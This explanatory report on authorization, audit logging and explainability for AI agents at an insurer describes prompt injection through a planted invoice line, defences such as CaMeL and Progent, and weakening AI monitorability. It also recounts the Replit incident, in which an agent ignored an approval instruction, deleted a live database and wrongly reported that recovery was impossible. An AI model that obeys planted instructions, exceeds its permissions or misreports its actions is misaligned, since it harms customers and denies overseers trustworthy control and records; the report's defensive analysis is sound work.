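| Pay €800 on this claim | No | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
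| Change the customer's bank details | No | No | No | Yes | Refuse |

For payments, the intersection comes down to the lowest limit in the chain, here €500. The clerk can still pay €800 herself.

If an agent can use only the permissions it shares with the clerk it acts for, it cannot open a policy that the clerk cannot read, even when it has to find out whether the policy covers theft. The insurer could reasonably let the clerk read the policies behind the claims she handles. A fraud-checking agent, however, is useful because it can search records of suspected fraud that a clerk should not browse. For those records, the insurer could run the search on its own authority and return only a verdict, such as "refer to an investigator". The clerk would still learn something she could not have looked up, so the insurer should set up that exception deliberately and keep the answer short.

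The prohibition changes nothing in this example, since neither the agent nor the clerk can edit bank details. It would matter if somebody later gave both of them permission to edit customer records. Even with the prohibition, if the payment tool accepts an account number from the agent, the agent can send €480 to a thief without changing the details on file. To prevent this, the insurer can build a tool that takes only a claim number and an amount, and looks up the customer's account itself.

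### When permission should end

A token's expiry time may not match the end of the task. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call that is legitimate as the first step of a task may not be legitimate as the fiftieth, because by then the user may have changed her instructions or the task may already be complete.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) compares three moments at which a system can check permissions. A check at the start of a task is simple but misses later changes, such as a clerk moving to another department. A check at every access catches these changes, but the task may then fail halfway and leave work to undo. A check before delivery keeps the result from the wrong person but may waste the work already done. For payments, the check has to happen at the moment of access, because a check before delivery would come after the money had been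 sent.

One of the scopes can also go missing. Tallam, of Kamiwaza AI, describes a fault in a live enterprise AI platform that was meant to confine each session to one workspace. When the link to the workspace failed, the software silently fell back to wider access instead of stopping. In terms of the formula, it treated the missing scope as "everything" when it should have treated it as "nothing". Later requests reached material outside the user's intended boundary. The fault came from ordinary decisions about error handling by competent engineers, not from an attack.

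### The confused deputy

Even a correct calculation leaves a weakness much older than language models. Norm Hardy named it in his 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which recounts events at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler wrote the output to that file and destroyed the billing information.

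Hardy found nothing wrong with the code that wrote the output. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy is a *capability*, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot give the compiler one, and typing the file's name does not make the compiler write to it.

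Prompt injection causes the same confusion. When the claims agent follows the instruction planted in the invoice, it uses the insurer's and the clerk's authority for a stranger's purpose. The agent is harder to protect than the compiler because the improper request arrives inside a document the agent is supposed to read, and the model's response to such a request varies.

The formula limits the damage, since the thief cannot reach another claim or take more than €500 at a time. But it would still allow a €480 payment on this claim, which is within all three scopes. A payment tool that accepts no account number is closer to Hardy's remedy, because the thief cannot specify where the money goes. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies capabilities consistently from the user to the final tool.

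### Where to check a call

Surapani and colleagues describe six places where software can check a tool call, from just beside the model to inside the system that receives the call. Checks near the model have more context, but calls that take another route can bypass them. The harness, for example, may have a record that the clerk asked about a bicycle and that the account number came from an uploaded invoice. Every payment call must pass the payment system's own check, but that system may receive only a valid token and a request for €480.

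In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a line telling it to email the user's salary details to an outside address. A check at the email service lacks the history of the task, so it must either block all outside email or let this message through. A check in the software that runs the agent can block the request without detecting that the line is malicious, because the task never included the salary system and the instruction came from an untrusted source. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend combining several checks. They estimate that a full check of task, delegation and history may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. This matters little for one payment but adds a noticeable delay over hundreds of calls.

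### CaMeL and Progent

In 2025, researchers published two systems that restrict tool calls in different ways. CaMeL keeps untrusted text out of the agent's planning. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), one model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program that fixes in advance which calls the agent can make. A second model reads the untrusted documents and extracts what the program needs, but cannot use sensitive tools. Other software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can apply rules before a call is made. For the bicycle claim, the program might open the file, extract the repair cost from the invoice and pay that amount, and nothing written in the invoice could add another step.

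The planted line can still corrupt a value. If the program also takes the account number from the invoice, the thief gets the money without changing the plan. CaMeL can enforce a rule that account numbers must come from the customer's record, but somebody has to write it. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without such rules.

They adapted AgentDojo, a widely used test in which agents handle email, messages, banking and travel while exposed to planted text meant to redirect them. Across five models, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Without CaMeL, the rate varied widely between models and was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5. The few attacks that still succeeded with CaMeL exploited messages between agents. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped create CaMeL.

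With this protection, agents complete fewer tasks. In a separate test of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the first model must write its program before it has seen any data. To get reasonable results, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact format of each tool's output to its description.

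*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent plan as it goes but checks each tool call against a list of rules. A model writes the first list from the user's request. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that permit it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. As the agent learns more, a model may propose new rules. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new list would permit any call that the old one blocked. If it would, the change needs approval. Otherwise it takes effect at once.

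With GPT-4o as the model, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another test, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person instead reviewed the first list and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

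*AgentSys* includes a direct comparison, which its creators ran on AgentDojo with the small model GPT-4o-mini. The figures in *AgentSys* (2026) show the trade-off clearly:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 30.0% |
| Progent | 7.2% | 63.4% |

AgentSys promotes a rival defence, and GPT-4o-mini is an old model. CaMeL probably causes less lost work with current models, because it depends on the model's ability to write a good program. Peters-Gill and colleagues found smaller losses with stronger models. The insurer could use something like CaMeL for routine claims, whose steps it can predict. Progent suits tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent finds.

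### The Surapani review

CaMeL and Progent deal with authorization at the moment an agent calls a tool. The review that Surapani and colleagues published in September 2026 also covers how authority reaches that point and what record remains afterwards. They arrange the parties in five layers, from top to bottom: the user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any agents it delegates to, and the tools. Authority should narrow on its way down. The review treats tools as things that agents need permission to use, but tools also return text, such as the repair invoice, which can carry instructions back up.

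From the failures in the literature, Surapani and colleagues derive seven requirements, which would apply to the insurer as follows:

| Requirement | At the insurer | Main gap in existing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Every payment leads back to a clerk through a verified chain | Each organisation can verify only its own part of the chain |
| Explicit delegation | A record names the claim, the actions, the amount and the period | No standard turns a task in ordinary language into terms a tool can check |
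| Narrowing authority | No agent passes on more than it received | Different products cannot verify this for each other |
| Limits on combination | The task limits what the agent may learn in total | No existing technology enforces such a limit |
| Validity in time | Permission ends when the task does, or when the clerk cancels it | Expiry follows the clock instead of the task |
| Independent enforcement | Something other than the model checks every call | No standard covers where and how to check |
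| Tamper-resistant records | The log names the person responsible, and the agent cannot alter it | Records from different organisations do not join up |

The proposed design has four layers: identity, delegation, enforcement and audit. It resembles Akidau's framework but splits authorization into delegation and enforcement, because granting authority well is no use if nothing checks how an agent uses it.

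Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of technology against the seven requirements. Limits on combination was the only requirement for which every family scored "partial" or "none". They also assessed three set-ups, including Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform, which did fairly well on enforcement because it checks permissions on every call. But when one Bedrock agent calls another, the second uses permissions attached to a role rather than a narrowed version of what the user delegated. None of the three set-ups narrowed authority as it passed from one agent to the next.

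These ratings are judgements based on papers and documentation, not test results. Two of the reviewers scored the seventy combinations independently and at first disagreed on nine. They caution that work they did not review may have filled the gaps they found.

### Permitted reads that reveal too much

The gap on combination matters because agents are very good at combining information. Suppose a sales manager at the insurer is allowed to see anonymous statistics on health claims by village and year of birth, as well as a customer list with names, villages and birth years. If only one customer in a village was born in 1961, an agent that reads both sources can tell him whether that customer claimed for psychiatric treatment. This can happen even though his permissions cover both reads and nobody has planted anything in either source.

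Tallam formalises the problem as an agent that has legitimate access to sources d₁ to dⱼ and combines them into a result, r = f(d₁, …, dⱼ). The question is whether the person who asked is entitled to r. The intersection formula cannot answer this because it applies to each action separately. Taking either source away from the manager would protect the customer, but it would also stop him from using that source for honest purposes.

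Managers of statistical databases and classified files have faced this problem for decades. With agents, nobody can specify exactly what the model will infer, and the agent may find new sources while it works. Tallam cites research in which agents with web search identified people from anonymised interviews, using searches that each looked harmless. In another study Tallam cites, an attack that split a request into harmless-looking subtasks succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

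Tallam considers the general problem unsolved. The insurer could forbid any task from reading both the health statistics and the customer list, but someone would have to think of that pair in advance. It could also record which sources went into each answer, though this helps an investigator more than the customer. Limiting agents to narrow tasks gives some protection, since an agent that can read only one bicycle claim has little to combine. That protection weakens if the agent carries memories from one task to the next.

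Another approach keeps sensitive data out of the model. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a gateway that stores each sensitive value and gives the agent a reference and a short summary instead. Only a separate program can turn the reference back into data, and only for an action that the company's policy allows. In Ma and Schmid's own tests with GPT-4o-mini, private data leaked in 3.2% of attacked cases, down from 94.0% without the gateway. The agent also completed fewer of the harmless AgentDojo tasks, 60.8% compared with 70.1%. The summaries still reveal some information, so an agent could combine those too.

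### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

Limiting an agent's permissions to a task requires somebody to describe the task. The clerk may instead ask the agent to find out why bicycle claims have doubled in one district and sort the problem out. Neither the clerk nor the agent can list in advance the files the agent will need, and "sort the problem out" could mean anything from writing to a customer to refusing to pay a claim.

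Open-ended requests are also easier to attack. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test that generates attacks automatically, grouped tasks by how much the user leaves to the agent. In banking tasks with no defence, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the request was most open-ended, 23.2% in the middle group and 13.9% when the user had specified everything. The groups were small, but the order was generally the same in the other kinds of task.

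A model can translate a vague request into a list of permissions. Surapani and colleagues consider this circular, because the model may be writing the list that should limit its own conduct. Progent partly avoids the problem by having a model write the first list before the agent reads anything an attacker could have planted.

The agent may still need more access later, and an attacker can ask for it in the same way. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The agent finds out only after opening the email that it must read other messages and post a summary to Slack. One of those messages then instructs it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Both requests arrive in the user's mail, and the solver can detect that each would widen the agent's permissions but not which is legitimate. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the proposed rule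 changes needed approval. A real, open-ended investigation might need many more approvals.

The insurer can avoid some of these decisions by separating reading from acting. Surapani and colleagues recommend that an agent that has read untrusted material should not automatically keep its power to write or send in the same session. The investigating agent could be allowed to read every bicycle claim in the district for an afternoon, with no power to pay or contact anyone, and return a list of proposed actions. Each proposal the clerk accepts would become a new task with its own narrow scope. The agent would still read many claims, so the problem of combined reads would remain, but a planted line could at most add a bad proposal to the list.

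## Observability and the record of what was done

Observability, the ability to establish what an agent did, requires more than ordinary system monitoring. IT departments monitor software mostly to check whether it is running, how fast it responds and how often it fails. Suppose the claims agent follows the instruction planted in the repair invoice and pays €480 to the thief. A monitoring system might show that instance 17 called the payment tool at 10:30 and that the call succeeded in 0.4 seconds, but a legitimate payment to a customer would produce the same entry.

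In the O'Reilly essay, Akidau argues that such metadata is not enough for agents. When conventional software makes a mistake, a programmer can look for the faulty line of code. A language model has no such line, and the same input may produce a different output next time, so an investigator depends on a record made at the time. For the €480 payment, a full record would contain the following:

| Part of the record | For this payment | What an investigator could learn |
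|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The clerk's request, the claim file and the full text of the invoice | Where the thief's instruction entered |
| Outputs | Each tool call the model requested, and its report to the clerk | Whether the report matches the payment |
| Tool arguments and responses | The amount, the account number and the payment system's confirmation | Who received the money |
| Versions | The model, instructions and tools in use at 10:30 | Whether a recent change might be to blame |
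| Delegation chain | Clerk 212, then the claims agent, instance 17 | Whose authority the agent used |
| Policy decision | "Allowed, under €500", with the version of the rule | Whether a control failed or no rule applied |

The record should include refused calls as well. Ten failed attempts to pay the same unknown account could reveal an attack before one succeeds.

### The Replit incident

Akidau objects to having the agent write the record, which would be the easiest way to get one, because an agent that is confused or under an attacker's influence will produce a log that is coherent and sounds confident but is wrong. For example, the claims agent could pay the thief and report that it had reimbursed the customer.

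In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reports. Its user was Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs. When he questioned the agent, it said it had run unauthorised commands and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. It also said it had panicked when its queries came back empty.

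The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the agent said it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

The agent's account was therefore right about the deletion, which Replit's chief executive confirmed, and wrong about the recovery. Nobody can check the claim about panic. The agent made all three statements in the same confident tone. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up the answer about recovery or not known what options existed. In either case, a list of backups kept by the database itself would have been a better source.

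Even the order of events is uncertain. Telang and colleagues place the agent's fake records after the deletion, but The Register reports that Lemkin was already complaining about fake data and fake reports before it. The public accounts rely heavily on his posts and screenshots, so outsiders cannot establish the order without an independent, timestamped log.

However, a log would not have saved the database. Replit responded mostly with controls. It separated development databases from live ones, improved rollback and began work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything.

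### Capturing the record

Other software can copy an agent's traffic as it passes. A gateway between the harness and the model can store all the model's inputs and outputs. The gate in front of the tools can store each call, the response and its own decision. The payment system can keep a separate log of payments. The agent doesn't need access to any of these records.

Each of these programs records only part of the task. Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that a gateway misses calls that bypass it and tools that run on the agent's own machine. The insurer can find some of these gaps by comparing the gate's log with the payment system's.

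An investigator also has to connect the entries. The harness can number every task and step, and record with each step the number of its task and the number of the step that started it. If the claims agent asks a second agent for a fraud check, the second agent's steps carry the same task number. The investigator can then trace a payment back to the model output that requested it, and to the invoice the model was given as input. If a tool doesn't pass on the task number, the link between the entries is lost at that point.

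Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) call such a trail "decision–action lineage" in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. It runs from the source data through the action to its effect, with an entry for every handoff between agents. The effect is easy to overlook. For example, a payment system may confirm that the money was sent before the customer has received it.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

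OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity, is developing a common vocabulary for these records. The basic unit is a span, which describes one operation, such as a tool call, from start to finish. Linked spans form a trace of the whole task. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model the agent requested and the model that produced the response. The insurer could compare the last two to detect whether its supplier had substituted another model, provided the supplier reports the model's name accurately.

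OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against recording instructions, messages and model outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. Recording tool arguments and results is also optional. An insurer that kept the default settings would learn that instance 17 had called the payment tool, but not how much it paid or to whom. Akidau's complaint that existing tools capture metadata instead of the full record is therefore fair, although OpenTelemetry made this choice partly to protect privacy.

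For live systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the span. The insurer can then let engineers see response times without letting them read customers' files. Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces, which is fine for measuring speed but could lose the record of an important payment. The conventions therefore recommend running content-upload software whether or not the span is sampled.

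These documents predate June 2026, when OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to their own repository. For an agent's run, the documents listed no field for the person the agent acts for or for a gate's decision, so a company would have to add its own. Wang, writing for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, found that on 21 August the conventions were still marked "Development" and had no official release. Companies can use them now, but names are likely to change, so each record should note which version it follows.

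### Detecting changes to the record

The store should be append-only, which means that it accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. An administrator might still find a way around that restriction. To make tampering detectable, the insurer can link the entries with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character produces a different fingerprint, and with a secure function it is practically impossible to find another text with the same one. Each fingerprint covers an entry's content and the fingerprint before it:

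fingerprint of entry n = hash(content of entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

Here are three entries for instance 17, with invented fingerprints much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the claim file | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Reads the repair invoice, including the planted line | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3 | Pays €480 to the thief's account | b904 | 2fd8 |

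Suppose an employee who helped the thief removes the planted line from entry 2. The entry's fingerprint changes to e35a, but entry 3 still contains the old one, b904, so a check of the chain reveals the change. The employee could recalculate entry 3 as well, and the chain would look intact. The insurer can guard against this by anchoring the chain, which means keeping a copy of entry 3's original fingerprint, 2fd8, where the employee cannot alter it, such as with an outside timestamping service. The copy would also reveal that someone had deleted entry 3, which the first two entries alone would not.

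If the insurer anchors the chain once an hour, the employee has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries. Anchoring more often shortens that time, but it costs more and reveals more to outsiders about when the agents are active.

Chains can also lose entries when several instances write at once. If instances 17 and 18 both read 2fd8 as the latest fingerprint and both add a fourth entry, the chain splits, and badly designed software may keep only one of the two entries. The insurer could have a single program put all entries in order, but every instance would then have to wait for it. Or each instance could have its own chain of numbered entries, so that a missing number points to a lost entry. The insurer would then anchor the latest fingerprints of all the chains together.

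### What a record can prove

A record that nobody has altered may still be false or incomplete. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, sets out what each mechanism can support, what has to be true for it to work, and what it cannot establish. Some of the main entries are:

| Mechanism | What it supports | What has to be true | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The record matches its original fingerprint | The record still exists, in a form that gives the same fingerprint each time | That the content is true |
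| Anchor | The record existed by a certain time | The outside service is available and open to independent checks | Exactly when the event happened |
| Signature | A particular key signed the record | Only its rightful holder can use the key | That the signer was honest |
| Recorded approval | The log contains a particular approval | Someone can verify the approver's identity and authority separately | That the approver understood the consequences |
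| Logging software | An event passed through the logger | Nothing can bypass the logger unnoticed | That no other relevant event happened |

The last row is the hardest to deal with, because no later check can recover an event that the logger never captured. Brömme proposes measuring coverage against a list of events that should be there:

C = M / N

N is the number of expected events, and M is how many of them have a valid entry. If the payment system made 1,000 payments for the claims agent and the agent's log has valid entries for 997 of them, C is 0.997 and the insurer has three payments to investigate. N has to come from a source independent of the agent's log. If the insurer counted the expected payments from that log, N would also be 997 and C would be 1, hiding the three missing entries. Even with an independent count, a score of 1 doesn't rule out missing entries for events that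 nobody expected.

Brömme also argues that whoever runs the agents should not have sole control of the evidence. Suppose the head of claims runs the agents, holds the signing keys and decides which records to anchor. After an embarrassing failure, that manager could anchor only the harmless records, and every hash and signature would still be valid. Letting one department control both the agents and the evidence is risky even if everyone is honest, because an attacker who breaks into its systems could corrupt both.

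Brömme's model therefore puts the evidence under a different executive and keeps auditing separate from both. A small company could get some of the same protection from separate keys, an outside auditor or an observer with read-only access. The auditor can also be wrong or compromised, especially if it is another agent. Brömme recommends that people regularly compare samples of its findings with the original records, but leaves open whether further layers of checking would solve the problem or just move it.

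Brömme, an independent researcher, presents the model as a draft and has not tested it. The limits of hashes and signatures follow from how they work, so no experiment is needed to establish those limits. It is less clear whether a company can list the expected events for an agent whose steps nobody knows in advance, and Brömme leaves that to future work. Payments are a relatively easy case because another system counts them.

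### Storage, personal data and volume

Akidau argues that storing complete transcripts costs very little compared with running the model that produces them. This is plausible for text, but a careless design can multiply the volume. A harness typically sends the model the whole conversation again at each step. If a ten-step task adds one page per step, a log that copies every input stores 55 pages (1 + 2 + … + 10) instead of ten. Storing each page once and referring to it afterwards avoids most of the repetition. OpenTelemetry treats cost as a bigger concern than Akidau does. It also warns that the content may exceed the size limits of monitoring systems, which is another reason to store the content outside them.

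A more serious drawback is that the transcript store would hold copies of the bank details, addresses and medical information that all the insurer's agents had read, so one break-in could expose all of it. Akidau acknowledges that the store needs its own access controls and retention limits, and must comply with the right to erasure under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

Erasure conflicts with an append-only chain, because removing an entry looks like tampering. To avoid this, the insurer can put only fingerprints in the chain and keep the content in a separate store. When it has to erase a customer's data, it deletes the content and leaves the fingerprint. Someone could still work out short content, such as a name, by guessing it and checking the guess against the fingerprint, so the insurer should add a random value before hashing and delete that value too. The chain then still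 shows that an entry existed, but nobody can prove what it contained. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that a company needs for legal claims, so the insurer should decide in advance which records it can justify keeping.

Complete records also quickly become too long to read. At 20 pages per claim, 1,000 claims a day would produce 20,000 pages. Much of the checking doesn't require reading, though. A simple query for payments to accounts not in the customer's file would find the €480 payment. For the rest, the insurer could read random samples and have a language model search for suspicious cases, as the AI Security Institute did when it looked for cheating.

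Brömme suggests a "historian", a component that labels the events most relevant to decisions, policies or incidents. This makes the record easier to use, but a faulty historian could make important entries hard to find. Brömme therefore wants the log to include the historian's own decisions and reasons, so that someone can check which events it left unlabelled.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

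The EU's AI Act will require the systems it classes as high-risk to log events automatically (Article 12), and it also covers how long the logs must be kept (Article 19). According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment and credit assessment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, 2026).

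Akidau wrote in April 2026 that the Act "already requires" transparency and explainability for high-risk systems. The Act was already law, but its main duties for those systems did not apply then and still do not. Data Governance Signal's *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty* reports founder Michael Cooper's argument that the delay leaves the logging duties themselves unchanged. The delay also gives the EU's standards committee time to write standards for how companies can comply. Once the EU has officially published those standards, it will presume that a company following them meets the corresponding duties.

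Many agents will fall outside these rules. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that settles bicycle claims probably would not. Even where the duty applies, a log of events may contain much less than the complete transcript Akidau wants. So an insurer that needs to trace a €480 payment will have to decide for itself how much to record.

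## Explainability and the reasons for an action

A complete record can show what the claims agent read and what it did next, but a customer whose claim it refuses will want to know why. Explainability means the insurer can give the reasons for the decision and justify it to the customer, a regulator or an auditor.

Suppose a customer claims €420 for a stolen bicycle. His file contains a bank statement showing what he paid for it, but no receipt. It also contains a note in which a clerk once called him a constant complainer. The agent reads the file and the policy, refuses the claim and tells him that he has not provided proof of purchase. When he asks why, he could be asking for any of three things:

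| Kind of explanation | The question | The answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of events | What did the agent do, and in what order? | It read the file, the note and the policy, then recorded a refusal |
| Cause | What made the model produce a refusal? | Perhaps the missing receipt, perhaps the note, perhaps both |
| Justification | Do the insurer's rules support a refusal? | Only if the policy does not accept a bank statement as proof |

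The insurer's logs show the sequence of events, but not what caused the refusal or whether it was justified. Whatever the cause, the refusal was wrong if the policy accepts bank statements and right if it requires a receipt. If the note caused a correct refusal, the insurer would still have a serious problem, because the agent might refuse the next customer who has a bad note even if she had sent her receipt.

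A customer deciding whether to appeal mostly needs the justification. A regulator who suspects discrimination and the engineer who has to fix the agent both need the cause.

### Replaying a decision

In the O'Reilly essay, Akidau says that a company must be able to "replay the agent's entire reasoning chain" for a regulator or a customer. But he also writes, more accurately, that a language model has "no logic to trace", so an investigator can only draw conclusions from its inputs and outputs.

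The insurer can read the steps in order, and it may also be able to run the same model on the same input again. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) repeated 1,264 questions unchanged and got the same choice every time. Rastogi used small models that anyone can download, set to always pick the most likely next word. An insurer that rents a model from a supplier may not have that setting, and the supplier may have withdrawn the version that refused the claim.

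Even repeating the run perfectly would show only that this input leads to a refusal, not which part of the input mattered. The transcript doesn't contain the calculation inside the model that turned the file into a refusal. Akidau's complete record is still worth keeping, because nobody can test what caused a decision without the exact input.

### Whether stated reasoning is the real reason

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the insurer stores that text, its record will appear to contain the agent's reasons. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects what drove the answer.

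One way to test this is to give the model a question with a hint that points towards a particular answer. If the model gives that answer because of the hint, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews this research, including work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* by Chen and colleagues (2025). Both teams found that models frequently relied on the hint without mentioning it. In the bicycle claim, the clerk's note could similarly tip the decision while the agent's reasoning discusses only the receipt.

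Other researchers alter the reasoning text. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues cut it short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a serious mistake doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that part of the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on its answer.

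A model's explanation of its own answer can mislead in the same way. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and cited occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed the person from white and never married to Black and divorced, the model reversed its prediction, although the occupation was the same and the explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. The paper presents this as an especially misleading case, but argues overall that such explanations do help people predict what a model will do.

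Other evidence supports stated reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. *Lie to Me* reports that models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than their counterparts in one comparison, which used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which edits would change their own decisions, and the larger models were right more often. Having models base their edits on a rationale made the edits look more like a person's but also made them less faithful. An insurer that instructs its agent to explain itself more clearly could therefore get explanations that are less faithful even though they are more convincing.

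Faithfulness varies with the model and the task, so nobody can quote a single rate that applies to a claims agent. Most of these tests also used short questions rather than long tasks with tools. Monitoring models may also be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that companies commonly have one model watch another by reading its actions and reasoning, both to stop harm and to understand incidents afterwards. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

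The insurer should still store the reasoning text, because it often shows investigators where to look. A mention of the clerk's note is a strong lead, but the note may have mattered even if the text doesn't mention it.

### Changing one fact

The insurer can test whether the note mattered by removing it and running the case again. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, applies this idea to the chain of thought. The tester changes the factors identified as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. If the agent gives a missing receipt as its reason for refusing a claim, adding the receipt should lead it to pay.

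A model's output can vary from run to run, so one rerun proves little. If nine of ten fresh copies of the agent refuse when given the original file, but only two of ten refuse when given the file without the note, then the note had a large effect, regardless of the agent's stated reasoning. The insurer should run these copies in a sandbox so that none of them pays or writes to the customer.

Rastogi's experiment shows why such tests need a control. Small models chose between several candidates, each with a short profile, and then explained what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected. Rastogi added either a sentence supplying the missing fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and asked again. In one set of tests, among the cases where only one of the two sentences led the model to choose the rejected candidate, it was the relevant sentence about 3.6 times as often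 as the irrelevant one. The stated reason therefore had some effect on the choice, but the same comparison gave no clear result in two other sets of tests. The clearest finding was that even the irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the profile the model had criticised than to one it had not mentioned. The insurer should therefore also try replacing the clerk's note with a harmless one. If that changes the decision as much as removing the note does, the insulting words may not be the cause.

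Changed-fact tests can also improve explanations as an agent produces them. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that sorts alerts about possible money laundering and cites evidence for each verdict. The researchers removed a critical piece of evidence and measured how well the system's explanations adjusted. A version that only retrieved and cited evidence scored 0.57, while the full system, which also checks what happens when facts change, scored 0.76. The gain is useful, but many explanations still cite evidence the system did not depend on.

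The method's main weakness is that it can miss a cause when either of two causes would be enough to produce the result. If the customer had sent neither a receipt nor a police report, and the agent refused claims missing either one, adding only the receipt would not change the decision. An investigator might wrongly conclude that the receipt was irrelevant. Testing facts in combination solves this, but ten facts have 1,023 possible combinations, so someone has to choose which ones to try. A successful test also does not show whether the insurer's rules allow the fact to affect the decision.

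### Citing the rule and the evidence

The insurer can require the agent to name the policy clause it applied and quote the passages it relied on. Other software can then check that the clause exists and that the quotations match the file. A clerk can judge whether the clause supports the refusal far faster than she could decide the claim from scratch.

These checks catch real mistakes. In Rastogi's study, about 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the fact that the model had reported missing. The models were small, so the rate for a current claims agent is probably much lower. The same kind of mistake would be easy to find in the bicycle claim if the policy accepts bank statements, since the statement is in the file.

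A correct citation justifies a refusal but does not show what caused it. The agent could refuse because of the note and then find a clause that supports the refusal. It can also cite a true reason that is of little use to the customer. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows this with an application for public housing in the US. A family had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which made them ineligible. A model correctly explained that their assets were too high. If the family reduced their assets and applied again, the agency would still refuse them because of the home.

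Arunkumar V describes exactly when an explanation avoids this. Let C be the facts that the explanation cites and the person could change. Let R₁ to Rₖ be the separate reasons for the refusal, each of them a set of facts that is enough to cause a refusal without the others. Changing the cited facts can reverse the decision only if C includes at least one fact from every reason:

C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i from 1 to k

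If the bicycle claim lacks both proof of purchase and a police report, the insurer has two reasons to refuse it, each containing one fact. If the explanation mentions only the proof of purchase, the customer finds a receipt and the insurer refuses him again because the police report is still missing.

Arunkumar V had 20 models explain refusals under seven sets of rules covering computer access, food assistance, public housing and student aid. The models received the rules, the request and the outcome, and wrote the explanation, but did not make the decisions. When several reasons could apply, 17,859 explanations stated at least one true reason in full, but in 37% of those, a person who changed everything the explanation cited would still have been refused. The strongest models gave workable explanations for 92% to 99% of these refusals. However, six of the nine runs with the strongest models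 or with reasoning switched on fell below 80% when four or more independent reasons applied.

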